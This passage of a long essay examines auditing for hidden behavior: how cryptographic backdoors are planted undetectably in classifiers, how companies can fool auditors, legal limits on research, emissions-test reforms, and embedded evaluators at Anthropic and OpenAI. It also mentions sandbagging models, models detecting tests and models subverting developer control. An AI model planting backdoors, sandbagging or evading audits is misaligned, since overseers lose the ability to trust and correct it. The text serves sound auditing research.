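Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that an auditor cannot detect with full access to the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. In one type, called random Fourier features, the developer picks the first layer of weights at random and never trains them. Training only determines how to combine the results. For an input *x*, the network's yes-or-no answer is the sign of the sum

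*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁ · *x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂ · *x* + *b*₂)) + ...

where the *g*s and *b*s are random and training sets the *w*s.

A dishonest developer draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret *k*. The weights look random, but each product *g* · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the sum and the answer also reverse.

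Detecting the difference would be as hard as finding short vectors in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A similar backdoor for neural networks with ReLU units relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

The developer can run the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees the same input with and without the secret can subtract one version from the other to recover the secret and use the backdoor too. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

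Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This does not mean that all backdoors are safe from discovery, since auditors have found many that were less carefully made. The white-box result is a proof of concept. Training a modern language model changes all of its weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training. They proved that no efficient inspection can clear every kind of network, but they did not prove that someone could hide a backdoor from white-box inspection of a chatbot.

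### Do the mathematical results of 2026 change this?

These guarantees would fail if someone found a way to solve the problems behind them in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

*An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs in October 2026 that the exponential time hypothesis, which stated that a certain logic problem takes exponential time, is false. Goldwasser and colleagues did not rely on this hypothesis. They need problems that have no polynomial-time solution, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential without running in polynomial time.

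The lattice results bear more directly on the backdoor. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. Its running time grows only slightly faster than polynomial. The algorithm exploits that structure, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, but the backdoor depends on lattices that need not have it. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that received the results in advance, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) adds that other findings in the collection strengthen the theory behind those systems. Even against the smallest versions of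 the structured-lattice standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

There has been some progress on unstructured lattice problems. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) solves "learning with errors", a close relative of the problem behind the white-box backdoor, for some choices of its parameters. The running time is about 2 to the power of *n*/ln ln *n*, ignoring a constant factor in the exponent. Since ln ln *n* is only 1.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 2.6 for *n* = 1,000,000, the running time is still very far from polynomial. None of these results concerns the planted clique problem.

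A developer can choose among signature schemes for the black-box backdoor. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate scheme that nobody had deployed, but breaking one scheme does not affect the others. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic led the NSA to urge an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. The findings might weaken some schemes in current use, but the NSA's advice suggests that it still trusts post-quantum schemes, many of which depend on lattices.

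The assumptions therefore appear intact. For Dual EC, the relevant problem is finding the number by which a point on an elliptic curve was multiplied. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum posted a faster-than-exponential algorithm for this problem in late October. If such an algorithm ever became practical, anyone could calculate *d* and use the backdoor, but that would not reveal who knew *d* in 2006.

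### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies of it. This can disable a backdoor that depends on a small, exact change to the input, but only if the noise is larger than the change. A developer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change, and too much noise makes the model's ordinary answers worse. For a chatbot, a rough equivalent might be to reword each message before the model receives it, which would destroy a five-token password but not a trigger based on the topic.

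More training might also overwrite the backdoor. Training on one correct example restored the sandbagging models' performance on a test, but nobody had built those models to resist training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A client who tried to train such a network would notice that nothing happened, which would be suspicious.

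The more thorough remedy is to control how the company trains the model. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation ran as specified. The client would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or have several parties generate them together so that one honest party is enough to keep them random. Like deriving Dual EC's *Q* in public, this replaces examining the product with checking how it was made.

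Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training alone. They also require the client to specify the algorithm and the data. A bank might be able to do this for a simple loan model, but the buyer of a leading language model is paying for the developer's knowledge of how to train it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider that case much harder and leave it open.

### When a company can recognize the auditor

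A company can deceive an auditor without cryptography by answering the auditor's questions with a model that obeys the rules and everyone else's with one that does not. Erwan Le Merrer, Gilles Trédan, Augustin Godinot and colleagues have studied such manipulated audits. The deception works if the company can tell which requests come from the auditor and the auditor sees only the answers to them. An account name, a special interface for regulators or a public set of test questions can each identify the auditor.

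Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 40 percent from another, equally creditworthy group. When the regulator sends test applications, the lender changes one answer in ten, so that both groups get 50 percent. A fair lender could have given the same answers. Asking more questions does not help, because all the answers come from the lender.

Requiring the lender to commit to one fixed model, in the hope of catching it in a contradiction, gives the regulator little protection if the model is flexible enough to fit any data. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved this in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024). With such a model, the answers already given do not restrict the other answers, so no choice of questions measures a property such as equal approval rates better than random questions do.

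Independent data from users removes the second condition. *On the Relevance of APIs Facing Fairwashed Audits* (2023), by Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, examines audits that compare a company's official interface with data collected from its public website. In the lending example, real applicants could give the regulator their applications and the decisions they received. The regulator would then submit the same applications and look for differences. Since the lender changes one answer in ten, the 3/*p* rule again means that about 30 records give a 95 percent chance of finding a contradiction.

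If the lender recognizes the old applications, it can repeat its original decisions, but then the regulator sees the real approval rates. The lender can avoid detection only if it knows which of the regulator's questions match a user's record. It could then answer those consistently and lie about the rest, so the regulator has to keep the records secret or ask only questions that match a record.

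Applicants who volunteer their records may not be typical, which matters for estimating how unfair the lender is but not for catching it in a contradiction. Because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, the auditor would need many answers from both sources and a statistical test like Gao and colleagues'. The users' conversations would also have to include everything that affects the answer, such as earlier messages and stored preferences, or an honest service could appear to contradict itself.

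## Who is allowed to look: law, terms of service and inspectors inside AI companies

In July 2015, two months before the Volkswagen scandal became public, the EPA wrote to the US Copyright Office to oppose letting car owners break the locks on their vehicles' software. The agency feared that owners would tamper with the emission controls. That September, EFF argued that researchers could have exposed Volkswagen earlier if copyright law had not discouraged them from looking.

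Section 1201 of the US copyright code, which Congress added in 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Engine software is copyrighted even when the driver owns the car, so an American who got around a control unit's read protection, as Domke did, would need an exemption.

### Research exemptions in the United States

The Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. After the Sony BMG affair, the 2006 round included one for people investigating security flaws in copy-protected CDs. According to EFF, two Princeton researchers, Edward Felten and Alex Halderman, knew about problems with Sony's software almost a month before the news broke but delayed disclosing them while they consulted lawyers.

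A broader exemption for security research followed in October 2015. It at first covered only certain devices, including cars, but the Librarian dropped that restriction in 2018. The current version has four main conditions:

- The researcher acquired the device lawfully or has permission from the owner or operator of the computer.
- The only purpose is to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
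- The researcher works in a setting designed to avoid harm to people.
- The findings serve primarily to make such devices or their users safer.

A defeat device may not count as a "security flaw", since polluting on the road does not make a car open to attack. A separate exemption for diagnosing and repairing vehicles might fit better. Neither exemption lets a researcher distribute a tool for breaking the lock, because the Librarian of Congress can suspend only the ban on circumvention itself.

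In the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. The Copyright Office acknowledged that the research was important but advised against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. Researchers had complained about closed accounts, usage limits and terms of service. The Office concluded that Section 1201 caused none of these problems, so an exemption would not fix them. This reasoning seems right to me, although it left the researchers' problems unsolved. The current exemptions expire in October 2027, and the rulemaking now under way will determine what replaces them. A new AI petition would probably meet the same objection unless it identified an actual digital lock.

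The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer without authorization. It rarely affects people who examine their own phones, but it may apply to people who test a chatbot, because the chatbot runs on the vendor's machines. Courts have narrowed the law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court found that researchers who planned to use fake accounts to test job websites for discrimination would not commit a crime merely by violating the sites' terms. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate the act by using information for a forbidden purpose if they were entitled to access it. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. A company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract or close their account.

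### Decompiling in Europe

The EU's 2009 software directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract can't take that right away. But Article 6 allows decompiling without the owner's permission only when it is indispensable for making another program work with the first one and the information needed isn't readily available elsewhere. The user may decompile only the necessary parts and may not use the results for anything else.

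The *Top System* ruling also allowed decompiling to correct errors, which is why Newag's lawsuit depends partly on whether Dragon Sector repaired anything. Decompiling a program only to learn whether it hides something doesn't fit well under either that ruling or the directive's interoperability exception. Watching what a program writes to a log or sends over the network is much closer to the "observe, study and test" that the directive protects.

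### What AI companies forbid

The contract is usually the more immediate obstacle for someone auditing an AI service. OpenAI's terms of use at the end of 2024 forbade users from reverse engineering its models, extracting output automatically, or getting around usage limits and safety measures. Anthropic's consumer terms also forbade reverse engineering. These clauses protect companies against copying and abuse, but an audit can look much the same to the company, because an auditor may need to send thousands of prompts or get past a safety filter to see what the model does without it.

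*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies protect researchers who follow certain rules. Companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend the researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbor). The paper cites the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned after he showed that its image generator could produce near copies of film stills.

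A person misusing a model could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that a company let an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension. In both cases the company would no longer decide alone who may examine its product.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws after they are discovered, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and a shared center that would pass each report to every affected company. The center matters because a trick that works on one model often works on others, and the person who finds it may not know whom else to tell.

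Companies have adopted parts of this. In 2024, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some research on models. Anthropic has paid outsiders who found general ways around its safeguards, and Google opened a reward program for AI flaws in October 2025, although it excluded most jailbreaks. OpenAI required a confidentiality agreement for a 2025 program that tested biological safeguards. By late 2026, no leading company appears to have promised the full safe harbor, and the shared center seems to remain a proposal. These programs also focus on ways users can make a model misbehave, and they have no obvious place for a report that the vendor itself has hidden something, such as the apostrophes in Claude Code.

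### How emissions testing changed after 2015

Emissions regulators already had the right to examine cars, so they changed how they used it. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet, and it would not say which conditions. Software like Volkswagen's, which detects a test by comparing the drive with reference curves, would have no curves for these tests. This screening caught Fiat Chrysler.

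Since September 2017, the EU has also required new diesel and gasoline models to pass an emissions test on the road. The car is driven for 90 to 120 minutes through city, country and motorway traffic, carrying portable instruments much like the ones the West Virginia team used. Two years later the requirement covered all new cars. The laboratory limit for diesels was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, and from 2020 new models had to stay below 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 milligrams.

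Carmakers in the EU must also declare and justify their emission strategies to the authority that approves the car, including every condition under which the controls work differently. American rules already required something similar, so Fiat Chrysler's failure to disclose its software was itself an offense. In the EU the detailed file is confidential, and independent laboratories that test the same car cannot read it.

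Real emissions did fall. In 2019 the German automobile club ADAC reported that diesels approved under the new road test emitted on average about three quarters less NOx than early diesels under the same Euro 6 standard. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the road test and how much from the declarations or the scandal itself. Because the road test's limits on temperature, altitude and driving style are published, a carmaker could still optimize for them. The rules did little about cars already sold, and the ICCT estimated in 2023 that about 13 million diesels with extreme NOx emissions were still on European roads.

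### METR at Anthropic

AI companies began admitting inspectors before any law required it. Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may already have done harm inside the company, and that it leaves out the company's own monitoring and procedures, on which much of the risk depends. A finished model may also detect that it is being tested.

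In October 2026, Anthropic gave what it called employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

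The terms had been stricter when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

METR began its largest assessment so far in August, before the new arrangement, to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it did use free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data.

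The inspectors saw records that no outsider could have obtained. These included training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on the company's own measurements.

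### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how METR compared this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

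The public sentence was literally correct if the factor was 1.97, much as Fiat Chrysler's denial may have been, but it understated how close the company was to an important threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, because the evidence included models that Anthropic had not released.

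METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

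For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe which important evidence was missing, and it did both. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Without the redacted evidence, readers cannot judge whether that range is too wide or too narrow. Brinsa quotes METR as acknowledging that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

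### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The access differs by organization and is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

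METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using samples of the model at different stages of training and records from OpenAI's monitors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire, which interprets the internals of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are meant to use its findings to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an assessment.

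Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of access unusually clearly. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff can read the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, along with selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for further access, and does not pay Transluce. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

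Under the terms of Apollo's agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells an assessor only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo, at least, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects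 to deepen the access over time.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents. If these are not enough to judge whether a company complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk to the public, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access through an API or other technical means, which the Act says can include source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

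| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors may see | Internal tools and data, much like the company's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor | Documents and model access, including source code, that it can justify demanding |
| What the public may not see | Material in agreed sensitive categories | Confidential material; for Transluce, also all results on internal-only models | Trade secrets and other confidential information |
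| Who decides on publication | METR, but Anthropic decides on redactions | The assessors, within limits set by their agreements | The Commission, within the law on confidentiality |

A company can refuse an invited assessor but not the Commission, though the public may learn less from the Commission's evaluation. The Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and does not require them to publish an evaluation. It also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could examine a model used only inside a company, where METR found the most informative evidence.

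### Can an invited inspector be an outsider?

An embedded assessor has internal documents and the company's permission, so is not an outsider in the sense that Domke or Russinovich was. People disagree about whether such an assessor can be independent.

A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot end its supervisors' access.

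METR's conduct since then counts against the first objection. It publicly contradicted Anthropic, its host, on a sensitive question, without payment and after Anthropic had seen the text. The objection about revocable access still applies, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid some disputes, and outsiders cannot see which ones it avoids.

The companies give several reasons for limiting what others see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. Security is also a reason to vet the people given access. According to Constantin's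 *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice for security flaws.

These are good reasons for keeping some things secret, which may well include a recipe for training a faster model, but they are weaker reasons for letting the company decide what stays secret. The emissions rules also protect carmakers' trade secrets, but a public authority reads the file and can refuse to approve the car. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.
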